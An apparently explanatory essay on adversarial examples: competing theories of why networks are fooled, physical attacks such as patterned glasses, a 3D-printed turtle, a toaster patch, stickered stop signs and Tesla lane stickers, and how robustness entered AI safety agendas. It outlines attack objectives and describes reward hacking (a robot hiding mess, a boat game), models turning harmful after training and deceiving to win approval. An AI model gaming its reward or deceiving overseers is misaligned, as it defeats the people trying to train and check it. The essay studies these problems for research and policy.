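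On this account, robustness requires an extremely low error rate. But photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Ilyas and colleagues object that people can train reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets, which the theory alone does not explain. The theory also does little to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because two networks can both have errors close to every point without having the same errors.

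Salvatore and colleagues studied the region of picture space that a network assigns to each class, rather than the whole space. They started with random noise and followed the gradient until a network was over 90 percent confident in a class such as "cat". They repeated this many times and measured how many dimensions the resulting pictures filled. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the pictures filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of one class filled about 10. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, though even the most robust filled about 250 dimensions. A few of their pictures looked like real horses, dogs or deer.

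This correlation is partly built into the method, which starts from random noise that already fills nearly every dimension. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify the noise as a cat, the resulting images are still almost pure noise, so they fill nearly every dimension too. The measurement shows how far networks are from human perception, but it may describe their vulnerability more than explain it.

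### Superposition

A more recent theory comes from interpretability research. Many interpretability researchers think that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal signals. A layer with 512 signals has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold more concepts if the directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. The overlap usually does no harm, because few concepts are present in any one picture. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested that attackers could exploit it.

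Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated directions. An attacker who activates each of those by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.0 to the signal for "cat" without putting anything cat-like in the picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this idea on small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 internal units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

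Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet18, a real image classifier, using sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's signals into separate concepts. PGD attacks raised the number of active concepts in the network's last stage from about 126 to 351, as the theory predicts. However, nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network more robust.

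In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks on one network transfer to another. They trained pairs of small networks, from different random starting weights, to represent seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its classes differently and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98 percent transferred. In networks with enough dimensions to keep all the classes apart, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

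The effect was weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps in the final layer to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when they forced the network to fit ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. It rose to 0.79 when they strongly penalized large weights, which makes a network use fewer dimensions. They concluded that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary.

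Superposition and non-robust features may be parts of the same explanation. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Under adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak ones, which left fewer features to overlap. The strong features were 30 times larger, though, which made the two groups fairly easy to separate.

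### Do people share the weakness?

If adversarial perturbations contain real patterns from the data, they might slightly affect people too. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed, Goodfellow and colleagues built perturbations that fooled several image classifiers, then showed the perturbed images to people for less than a tenth of a second. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, which is visible but doesn't hide the object. People choosing between two labels, such as cat and dog, made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same perturbation added upside down.

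In a 2023 study, a Google DeepMind team removed the time limit, showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels.

The effect on people is small, only a slight bias in a forced choice, while networks confidently misclassify images with similar changes. Still, the bias is hard to explain if the perturbations only exploit quirks of particular networks. Attacks on robust networks affect people more strongly, as Bartoldson's team found when they tried to classify the images that had fooled their best model.

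### Which explanation fits best?

Recent tests suggest that the MIT group and Nakkiran were each right about different adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of a network from different random starting weights, then checked how much each attack on the original changed the copies' answers. Very small perturbations often exploited bugs that affected only the original, while larger ones mostly changed features that all the networks used. Adversarial training protected well against the bugs, but on CIFAR-10 it broke down at a perturbation size of around 32/255, which was large enough to change the features the network relied on.

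After slight rotation, cropping or recolouring, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95 percent of the time, while 86 percent of the examples built not to transfer went back to the right label.

Transfer also depends on what two networks have in common. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that shared network design mattered most for one attack, while shared training data and pretraining (general training before the final task) mattered most for another. The feature account predicts the effect of shared data. The effect of shared design suggests that a network's design also influences which patterns it learns.

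There is still no consensus, as Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge, but non-robust features are the best-supported explanation for adversarial examples that transfer between networks. The moved-label experiment used real photographs, and its result is very hard to explain if perturbations contain nothing useful. The evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes mostly from small or deliberately constrained networks, and the geometry of high dimensions does not explain why different networks make the same mistakes. Both may still matter. Superposition could be how networks store fragile patterns, and high dimensions let an attacker combine many small changes.

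## Which demonstrations reached the public and policymakers?

Goodfellow's team fed the panda's altered pixel values directly into the network. Someone trying to fool a security gate or a car has to get the change through a camera, whatever the lighting, angle and distance. Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio took a first step in 2016, when they printed altered photographs, took pictures of the prints with a phone, and found that many still fooled a classifier. The conditions were easy because the phone faced the paper almost squarely and software straightened and cropped each picture. Over the next three years, other researchers made adversarial examples famous by building objects that worked in harder conditions.

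### The eyeglass frames

In 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, attacked face recognition with patterned glasses. They had first tried changing a whole face on the computer, which worked every time with an average change of 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of about 23 levels, which would swamp a change that small. They therefore allowed large changes in a small area, a pair of frames covering about 6 percent of the picture. They chose the colours by solving:

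minimize over r: sum over photos of loss(photo + r, target person) + κ₁ × roughness(r) + κ₂ × unprintability(r)

Here r is the pattern on the frames. Summing over many photos of the wearer makes the pattern work in more than one pose, and the other two terms favour smooth patterns in colours a printer can reproduce. The team printed each pair on glossy paper for about 22 cents and stuck the printout to real frames.

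Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with neutral expressions. The attack was white-box. One target network was trained to recognize only ten people and the other 143, and both groups included the wearers. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence passed a threshold that a real operator might set.

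| People known to the network | Person impersonated | Success rate | With a confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | One of the authors | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The man the network misidentified as Jovovich became the standard illustration. Boing Boing (2016) reported the 87.87 percent success rate and listed Powell among the people "whose faces were stolen", though the attempt to impersonate Powell failed on five pictures out of six. The team also fooled Face++, a commercial service, but only by uploading edited images.

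### Does a moving camera spoil the attack?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that the known attacks would fail because a car films a road sign continuously as it approaches from a distance. They printed altered stop signs on ordinary paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran the pictures through YOLO, which finds and labels objects in a scene. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65 percent of the unaltered signs and 29 percent of those altered with a multi-step attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28 percent of the unaltered signs and 27 percent of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect.

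The title claimed more than the experiment could support. YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at the longer distance, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. One set of altered signs, made with the fast gradient sign method against a different model, became more effective farther away. Lu and colleagues were more careful in the text, where they asked whether anyone could build an example that worked from most viewpoints.

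OpenAI answered Lu and colleagues within days with *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017). It conceded that ordinary adversarial examples fail when the image changes, and that a zoom of 0.2 percent could be enough. But it also presented a picture of a kitten that a classifier labeled a desktop computer or a monitor at many sizes and angles. Anish Athalye, who did the work, told Quartz that he had wanted to know whether "a determined attacker could break it", in remarks reprinted in Jalopnik's *Hackers Could Confuse Driverless Cars By Manipulating What They See*. The kitten showed that changes of viewpoint alone do not protect a classifier, but Lu and colleagues had tested a detector.

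### The turtle and the toaster

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned the kitten technique into a general method called Expectation Over Transformation. The attacker lists the ways the scene might vary, such as rotation, distance, lighting and printing errors, and searches for an object x′ that works on average across them:

maximize over x′: average over t of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ × distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

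Each t is one random combination of conditions, t(x′) is the image the camera would capture under those conditions, and λ sets how strongly to penalize visible changes.

For a solid object, the attacker adjusts the colours on its surface and uses 3D-rendering software to compute how it would look from each angle. The team made a turtle this way with a commercial colour 3D printer and photographed it from 100 different viewpoints. Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in two. It labelled a baseball an espresso, as the team intended, in only 59 photographs. It misclassified none of the photographs of an unaltered turtle from the same printer.

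The turtle is the cleanest of these demonstrations because it fooled the model from nearly every side, and the model was a widely used one that others had trained. But the attack was white-box, and the team picked the alarming label, "rifle", at random from the ImageNet categories.

In December 2017, Brown, Mané and colleagues published *Adversarial Patch*, which dropped the requirement that the attack be hard to see. They optimized a garish round sticker over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so that an attacker could print it without knowing the scene. In their best-known example, the classifier VGG16 was 97 percent confident that a photograph of a banana on a table showed a banana. With the sticker beside the banana, it was 99 percent confident that the photograph showed a toaster.

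Brown and colleagues built that sticker with full access to five classifiers, including VGG16. When they tried it on an independent phone app, it worked only if it filled a large part of the picture. They thought the attack worked because an ImageNet classifier must give one label to a whole scene, so it learns to pick the most prominent object, and the sticker is more prominent than any real object. They expected a detector, which labels each object separately, to report a toaster where the sticker was and still see the banana.

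### The stop sign

The stop sign with stickers had the most influence, probably because anyone can imagine the accident it could cause. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white rectangular stickers on a real stop sign, arranging them to look like graffiti, so that a classifier would classify it as "Speed Limit 45".

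The team had built the classifier, a small network that could recognize 17 American road signs and was right on 91 percent of its test images. It misclassified the stickered sign as the team intended in all 15 still photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away. Some of these results were close. From one angle, the network gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37 percent and "Stop" 31 percent. For the road test, the researchers fixed a phone to a car, drove straight at the sign at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame of the video. The attack succeeded in 84.8 percent of those frames. The researchers had cropped every image to the sign by hand. When they cropped more loosely and at random, the average success rate was 70 percent.

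The tests with stickers on road signs involved no self-driving system, but many accounts described one. Schneier on Security's *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* said in 2017 that the stickers could make "a car" misread the sign. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* said they had tricked "a self-driving car". The error also appears in a philosophy paper, Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which describes automated vehicles that mistake altered stop signs for yield signs and "blow through" them.

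Lu's group objected again in October 2017 with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran the Eykholt team's own videos through two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both found the altered signs about as well as normal ones. The group argued that hand-cropping removes most of the variation that a moving car creates. A detector has to find the sign and never frames it exactly, so the pattern keeps shifting within the frame. Its input also includes the sign's surroundings and has more detail than the 32-by-32-pixel crops that the classifier received.

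Two months later both sides had fooled detectors. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, from the stop sign team, described new stickers that hid a sign from YOLO until the camera was close. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), from the doubters, also reported success, but only with drastic changes to the sign's appearance. Lu, Sibai and Fabry printed three designs and drove past them. Two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third and most extreme fooled it more often, possibly helped by a tree behind it that reduced the contrast.

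*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) later reported that stickers hid the sign from YOLO in 85 percent of video frames indoors and 63.5 percent outdoors. A poster covering the whole sign, designed to fool YOLO, also hid it from Faster R-CNN in 40.2 percent of outdoor frames. These attacks worked at distances of up to 30 feet, which a car at 20 miles an hour covers in about a second. The team left tests on moving vehicles to future work.

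Lu's group was therefore right about the attacks that existed in mid-2017 but wrong to expect movement to protect cars in general. Missing a sign in some frames may not change how a car drives, because the car combines many frames and seeing the sign in a third of them may be enough. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking objects from frame to frame made attacks on driving systems harder, though careful attackers could still succeed.

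### Three squares on the road

Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, tested a Tesla Model S running software from 2018. Its report, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), describes how the researchers reverse-engineered the driver-assistance software to find out how its networks used the cameras.

Researchers first tried to make Tesla's Autopilot miss a real lane marking, but found that the system had "good robustness", according to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*. It was easier to make the system see a lane that wasn't there. When they added three small squares to a camera image, the software detected a lane with high confidence. When they put stickers on a real road, the car steered into the lane for oncoming traffic. They also switched on the wipers by showing the car an image calculated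 to trigger them, on a television in front of the windscreen.

Tesla replied that drivers must be ready to take over at any time, and that it had "never seen a single customer" affected by any of the research. Relying on the driver makes sense for a system that requires supervision, but would not protect a car without a driver. The lab showed that an attacker could cause the failure with stickers, but its summary doesn't give a success rate.

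Some coverage confused the sticker attack with a separate, more ordinary hack, in which the lab broke into the car's computer and steered the car with a gamepad. Tesla said it had already fixed the flaws used in that hack. CyberScoop conflated the two when it reported that a firmware vulnerability let outsiders take over the steering and push the car into the opposite lane. The sticker attack needed no break-in, and a firmware patch would not have stopped it.

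### From road signs to regulations

The stop sign entered policy debate almost immediately. In February 2018, 26 authors from universities, OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a widely read report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI. It defines adversarial examples as "inputs designed to be misclassified by machine learning systems" and warns that attackers could use them to crash self-driving cars. Its example is a stop sign image "with a few pixels changed", which is closer to the digitally altered panda image than to the stop sign demonstration, which used stickers.

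The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defense, said in its 2021 final report that the threat of attacks on AI systems was "not hypothetical" and that attacks were already affecting commercial systems. But the commission counted data poisoning and model copying as well as evasion, so its statement is not evidence that anyone had attacked a car with stickers.

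Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, "where appropriate", against several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This wording is close to Goodfellow's broad definition. It does not limit the size of the change or mention images, which suits the law well because a rule covering only invisible perturbations would have missed every object described above. Article 15 does not specify how robust a system must be.

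NIST used familiar examples to explain its taxonomy of attacks. When it announced the January 2024 edition, it gave two examples of evasion: marks on a stop sign that make an autonomous vehicle mistake it for a speed limit sign, and confusing lane markings that make a vehicle veer off the road. The 2025 edition still describes adversarial examples in terms of "minimal perturbation", but it also has a section on real-world evasion with cases that look quite different.

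### What real attackers have done

NIST's main case is ID.me, a company that checks identities for US government agencies. In the second half of 2020, it recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check, mostly to claim unemployment benefits. People wore masks, held up pictures of others or used deepfakes. In a later fraud case, prosecutors said a man from New Jersey had got past the check by wearing wigs. NIST also cites work by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues on a commercial detector of phishing pages. They examined 100 pages that attackers had disguised and found that the attackers had used cropping, blurring and masking rather than calculated perturbations.

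Real attackers do fool machine learning systems on purpose, and under the broad definition the inputs they use are adversarial examples. But Goodfellow knew of no attacks in use like those in the famous demonstrations when he spoke to Popular Science for *Researchers Have Successfully Tricked A.I. Into Seeing The Wrong Things*, and as of late 2026 there appears to be no public record of anyone causing a crash or break-in with an optimized sticker, patch or pair of glasses. Some attacks could have gone unnoticed, since the stop sign stickers were designed to pass for graffiti. A simpler explanation is that criminals have cheaper methods. Jalopnik suggested in 2017 that a black marker and some poster board might work just as well on a driverless car.

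The papers were mostly open about their experimental conditions, and they corrected the mistaken belief that cameras and movement would eliminate the problem. But readers of the press coverage could easily conclude that researchers had made a self-driving car run a stop sign. Specialists have also grouped invisible and visible attacks together. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, call perturbations that people cannot see "a huge risk" to automated driving, but the attacks that worked on road signs used changes that anyone standing nearby could see.

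## How did robustness enter AI safety research agendas?

The stop sign and the turtle showed what a human attacker could do to a vision model, but researchers worried about advanced AI were concerned that a network could also be fooled without a human attacker. If a trained network scores an AI system's behaviour, and training rewards the system for high scores, training pushes the system towards inputs that fool the network. This idea appeared in June 2016 in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems by six people from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They included Paul Christiano, who had attended MIRI's first research workshop in 2012, and Dan Mané, who later worked on the toaster sticker.

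### The cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot learns from a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing.

| Problem | Cause | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective omits things people care about | Knock over a vase to clean faster |
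| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Cover a mess with something it can't see through |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective often is too expensive | Throw away something that belongs to someone |
| Safe exploration | Learning means trying unfamiliar actions | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Use harsh factory chemicals in an office |

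"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking. A sophisticated reward has to refer to abstract concepts, such as whether a room is clean, and a neural network may have to learn them. A robot trained to raise that network's score would gain from any view of a dirty room that the network scored as clean. Amodei and colleagues described this as "an adversarial relationship" between the system and its reward function. They suggested adversarial training as one remedy, and another was to make the reward function an agent that looks for situations the robot's system rates highly but a person rates poorly.

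They also warned that resistance to adversarial examples would prevent only some reward hacking. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn that reward by closing its eyes, without fooling any network.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used "robustness" to refer to distributional shift rather than adversarial examples. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model given unfamiliar data to perform well often and to detect when it was performing badly. Some of them had built speech recognizers that were trained on clear recordings and failed on noisy ones while remaining highly confident.

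One remedy Amodei and colleagues reviewed gives training examples different weights. If noisy recordings make up 5 percent of the training data but 50 percent of what the system will hear in use, each one gets a weight of ten. The method assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, which they considered a very strong assumption that nobody can test. Their account does not include anyone trying to make the model fail, because they left malicious attackers to computer security, which they listed as a related field.

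### Writing for machine learning researchers

Amodei and colleagues chose an office robot deliberately. Public discussion of AI accidents had concentrated on superintelligence, and they thought this focus could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They wanted problems that people could run experiments on straight away, and they proposed experiments for each of the five problems.

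Conn's *Transcript* (2016), an interview the Future of Life Institute published that August, gives Amodei's reasons at more length. He had read Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about AI smarter than humans and found them thought-provoking. He thought their scenarios were roughly what the five problems would look like in an extremely powerful system. His disagreement with them was "more tactical", in that he wanted to test an idea, see which part of a problem it solved, and try again.

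Amodei said that both camps had received the paper well. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of worries about long-term risk, had told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei credited the paper's concreteness, since many doubters had objected that they couldn't see how anyone would work on the problem. An author speaking two months after publication isn't the best judge of a paper's reception, but Etzioni's praise is stronger evidence because it came from a critic.

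MIRI's own machine learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), organized eight research areas around two obstacles: specifying the right objective and avoiding harm when the objective is slightly wrong. Robustness to attack was not one of the two. MIRI did take some interest in the subject. Its *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* in the summer of 2016 included a talk by Tom Dietterich on making AI more robust by detecting anomalies.

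### Two workshops

The two meanings of robustness soon merged. In September 2016 Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", invited papers for a workshop on reliable machine learning at NIPS, the field's largest conference. Steinhardt's *CfP* (2016) asked how to make a system robust to "novel or potentially adversarial inputs", which put unfamiliar data and deliberate attacks under one heading. Another of the workshop's five topics was value learning, which means getting a system to learn what people want. The sponsors included the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder concerned about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute reported that this workshop also covered long-term problems, while two other events at the conference covered only near-term ones.

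In December 2017, three of the earlier workshop's five organizers held another, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues). It listed three central challenges. One was engineering reliable systems, which included robustness to "distributional shift, model misspecification, or adversarial data", and adversarial training was one suggested method.

In the morning, Goodfellow argued that aligned AI would depend on solving adversarial robustness. After lunch, Christiano spoke about learning from human feedback, and later Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, spoke about learning reward functions. Gillian Hadfield compared alignment to the problem of writing contracts that cannot cover every eventuality. The day ended with an open discussion of unsolved problems in alignment. Five years after MIRI's separate workshop on logic, people with similar worries were speaking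 alongside Goodfellow at a mainstream conference.

### Worst cases with no cap

Christiano had already given robustness a larger role than it had in "Concrete Problems". In a February 2017 essay, he named reliability and robustness as one of three promising directions for alignment research, along with learning rewards from people and extending human judgment to tasks people cannot evaluate. Ordinary training aims at average performance, so a model may behave arbitrarily badly on unfamiliar data or on a small part of its training data. He thought researchers understood this problem well but neglected it because most of them worked on performance.

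A year later he narrowed the goal to eliminating malign failures, in which a model uses its abilities to do something actively harmful. Benign failures, in which a model is merely incompetent, would be acceptable. A model could mistake a panda for a gibbon, as long as no input ever led it to cause a catastrophe.

This standard is looser than robust accuracy because it allows many wrong answers, but stricter because it applies to every input the system could receive, while robust accuracy covers only small changes to a test image.

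Christiano considered three approaches, all with roots in mainstream research. The first was adversarial training, for which he cited the panda paper. The weakness of adversarial training is that a search may miss failures that will eventually occur in the real world. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, as he imagined, the 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years, so a developer who stops after a few months would leave most failures undiscovered.

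The second approach was verification, or proving that no bad input exists. For an image classifier, the property to prove is simply that the label stays the same for any change to the image within the cap. Nobody has a similar formal definition of "catastrophic", which Christiano called the more serious obstacle. The third was transparency, or looking inside a model for signs of how it would behave in other conditions. He wrote that if none of these approaches worked, it would cast serious doubt on whether aligned machine learning was feasible.

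Readers on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, were less sure that the standard was necessary. One pointed out that researchers could spend years trying to guarantee robustness without succeeding, while the systems people built turned out to be robust enough to avoid catastrophe. Christiano wanted methods that would work even if nature behaved like an adversary, because he expected people to be too optimistic about anything less. The disagreement is partly about evidence, since a system that has never failed catastrophically may be safe or may just not have received an input that would make it fail.

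*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a research agenda written at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, applied adversarial training to inner alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the objective it was trained on and not some other goal that happened to produce the same behaviour in training. A model with this problem might perform well throughout training but behave "unacceptably" on some input once in use. The agenda gave adversarial training the new purpose of finding the conditions under which an apparently cooperative system would turn harmful.

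### Specification, robustness and assurance

DeepMind researchers made robustness one of two categories of AI safety problems in a set of simple game-like environments they released in 2017 for testing AI agents. Each environment had a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. The researchers called a problem one of specification if the agent's reward differed from that measure, and one of robustness if the two matched but the agent still behaved badly. Robustness problems included distributional shift and adversaries.

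In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added a third category, assurance, to specification and robustness in the first post on DeepMind's safety blog. Vika's *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018) announced the blog to the alignment community. The organizers of *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 ICLR workshop, adopted all three categories. They defined specification as "defining the purpose of the system", robustness as "designing the system to withstand perturbations", and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling what the system does.

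A perturbation in this sense is any disturbance, including a new environment as well as altered pixels. The workshop's robustness topics were adapting to change, verification, worst-case performance and safe exploration. The workshop therefore treated two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), distributional shift and safe exploration, as kinds of robustness, and placed reward hacking and side effects under specification.

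Under this scheme, the problem that had brought adversarial examples into "Concrete Problems" falls into two categories. When an agent exploits an error in a learned reward function, the agent has the wrong objective, which is a failure of specification. The error is also a failure of robustness, because the network that computes the reward has given a wrong answer to an unusual input. Someone working on only one of the categories could reasonably leave the problem to people working on the other.

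The three categories also reached policymakers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used them to introduce AI safety in a series of briefs. They also suited researchers who saw no sharp line between safety and good engineering. Pushmeet Kohli, who led a research team at DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that robustness is part of building AI, just as keeping a bridge standing is part of designing it. This view gives every AI developer a good reason to care about robustness, but it also raises the question of why people worried about catastrophe should work on it if ordinary engineers will anyway.

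### Unsolved Problems in ML Safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a new list of problems, divided the subject into four areas and put robustness first. Steinhardt and John Schulman, who had both worked on the 2016 list, helped write it with Dan Hendrycks, a Berkeley researcher who wanted to recruit more machine learning researchers to safety, and Nicholas Carlini, who had spent five years breaking defenses.

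| Area | Aim | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand hazards | Rare events, adversaries |
| Monitoring | Identify hazards | Anomalies, honest and well-calibrated outputs, hidden functions |
| Alignment | Steer models | Choosing objectives, optimizing them, preventing models from gaming them |
| External safety | Reduce hazards in how people handle models | Cybersecurity, better decisions by institutions |

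Hendrycks and colleagues wanted models that are "resilient to adversaries, unusual situations, and Black Swan events". A Black Swan is a rare, high-impact event that past experience gives little reason to expect. Their main example was the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and to one another, erasing a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

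Hendrycks and colleagues also used stop signs, but without stickers. A traffic officer may hold one upside down, and others appear on shirts and the sides of buses. A car has to recognize real signs and ignore these. They noted that even huge amounts of driving data had not made vision systems reliable in such cases.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) urged researchers to spend less time on norm bounds, which limit how much an attacker can change an input. Malware doesn't have to resemble any particular harmless program to evade a detector, and someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the picture. The paper also argued that some assumptions were too harsh on the defender. It may be possible to stop an attacker who cannot see the model and can send it only a few queries, and a self-driving car can compare the views from several cameras. In 2019, Carlini and his co-authors had told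 defenders to assume a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model. The later advice doesn't contradict this, because a company may also want to know how hard its system is to attack under real conditions.

### When the attacker is another model

Hendrycks and colleagues linked robustness to alignment much more explicitly than Amodei's team had. Designers usually cannot write down what they want, so they train a system on a proxy, a measurable substitute such as clicks or human approval. Systems often learn to score well on the proxy without doing what the designers wanted. In one boat-racing game, an AI player scored well by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, without finishing the race. If the proxy is a neural network, a second network trained to maximize the proxy's output is rewarded for finding the proxy's errors, much as an image attack finds a classifier's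 errors. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that learned proxies must become adversarially robust.

When a system picks the answer that a network scores highest, that score tends to be too high, even if the network's scores are right on average. Suppose the network's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the system produces 1,000 equally good answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.2 too high on average, although the answer is no better than the rest. The expected error grows as the system tries more answers.

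The comparison with images has limits. An image attack stays close to a picture with a known label, but a system trained against a learned reward can produce any output, and perhaps no one can say what score that output deserves. Proofs and leaderboard results for small perturbations therefore offer little assurance about such systems. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended regularly testing reward functions for loopholes and monitoring for systems that win approval through deception.

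Many alignment plans use helper models to train or check a main system. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, argued that robustness matters most in helpers that supply the training signal, because training directly rewards the main system for exploiting their flaws. It considered an interpretability tool safer if the main system's training doesn't depend on the tool's output.

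Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted safety research to start early, because solutions need years of scrutiny. They cited a peer-reviewed proof of the four colour theorem, which is about colouring maps. Years passed before someone found the flaw in that proof. Defenses against adversarial examples had usually failed much sooner, but only because a few people kept trying to break them.

### Where robustness stands now

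Some researchers continued to treat robustness as a main research area. A 2023 survey led by researchers at Peking University listed it as one of four objectives of alignment, alongside interpretability, controllability and ethicality. In most recent agendas, though, robustness has become a property that several other research programmes depend on.

DeepMind's own agenda shows the change best. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) deals with AI that could match the top 1 percent of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. It sorts risks largely by who intends harm, and robustness is no longer a category. Its parts have gone to three places:

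- **Misuse**, where a person uses the system to do harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the models must also resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around that training.
- **Misalignment**, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. "Robust training" means widening the range of inputs in training, partly through automated adversarial training, so that the model doesn't misbehave in new situations.
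- **Mistakes**, where the system does harm without realizing it. Shah and colleagues leave these out of the agenda.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", one of the most detailed agendas from a leading laboratory, excludes mistakes because they involve no adversary, so testing and other standard safety engineering should greatly reduce the risk. It also covers only harms severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, and gives a self-driving car crash, the kind of accident that made adversarial examples famous, as an example of a harm outside its scope.

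Hendrycks's group would probably object to this exclusion, since the Flash Crash required no adversary and its trading systems were not especially capable. Shah and colleagues argue that existing practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they admit this is partly because they count only very great harm as severe. Their argument is weaker for a mistake that many copies of one model could make at once, because human mistakes are seldom so closely correlated.

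The practices of adversarial robustness research have lasted better in safety agendas than "robustness" has as a heading. Shah and colleagues suggest giving the people who test a safeguard full knowledge of how it works and keeping them separate from the people who built it. Carlini and others had reached much the same advice by breaking defenses whose designers had tested their own work. Shah and colleagues' agenda also assumes that training will leave weaknesses, so its second line of defense treats the model like an untrusted employee, with limited access and constant monitoring.

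Other laboratories gave robustness less attention in the plans that Shah and colleagues compare with their own. They say they put significantly more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security than Anthropic did in 2023, and that OpenAI's 2022 plan concentrated on automating alignment research. Both plans were at least two years old when Shah and colleagues, who work for a competitor, made the comparison.

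International groups have made similar choices. In 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divided research into developing trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after release. It reflects the views of more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, splits the development part into specification, design and verification, with no heading for robustness at that level. In 2018, DeepMind had made specification one of its three categories and verification a topic under robustness.

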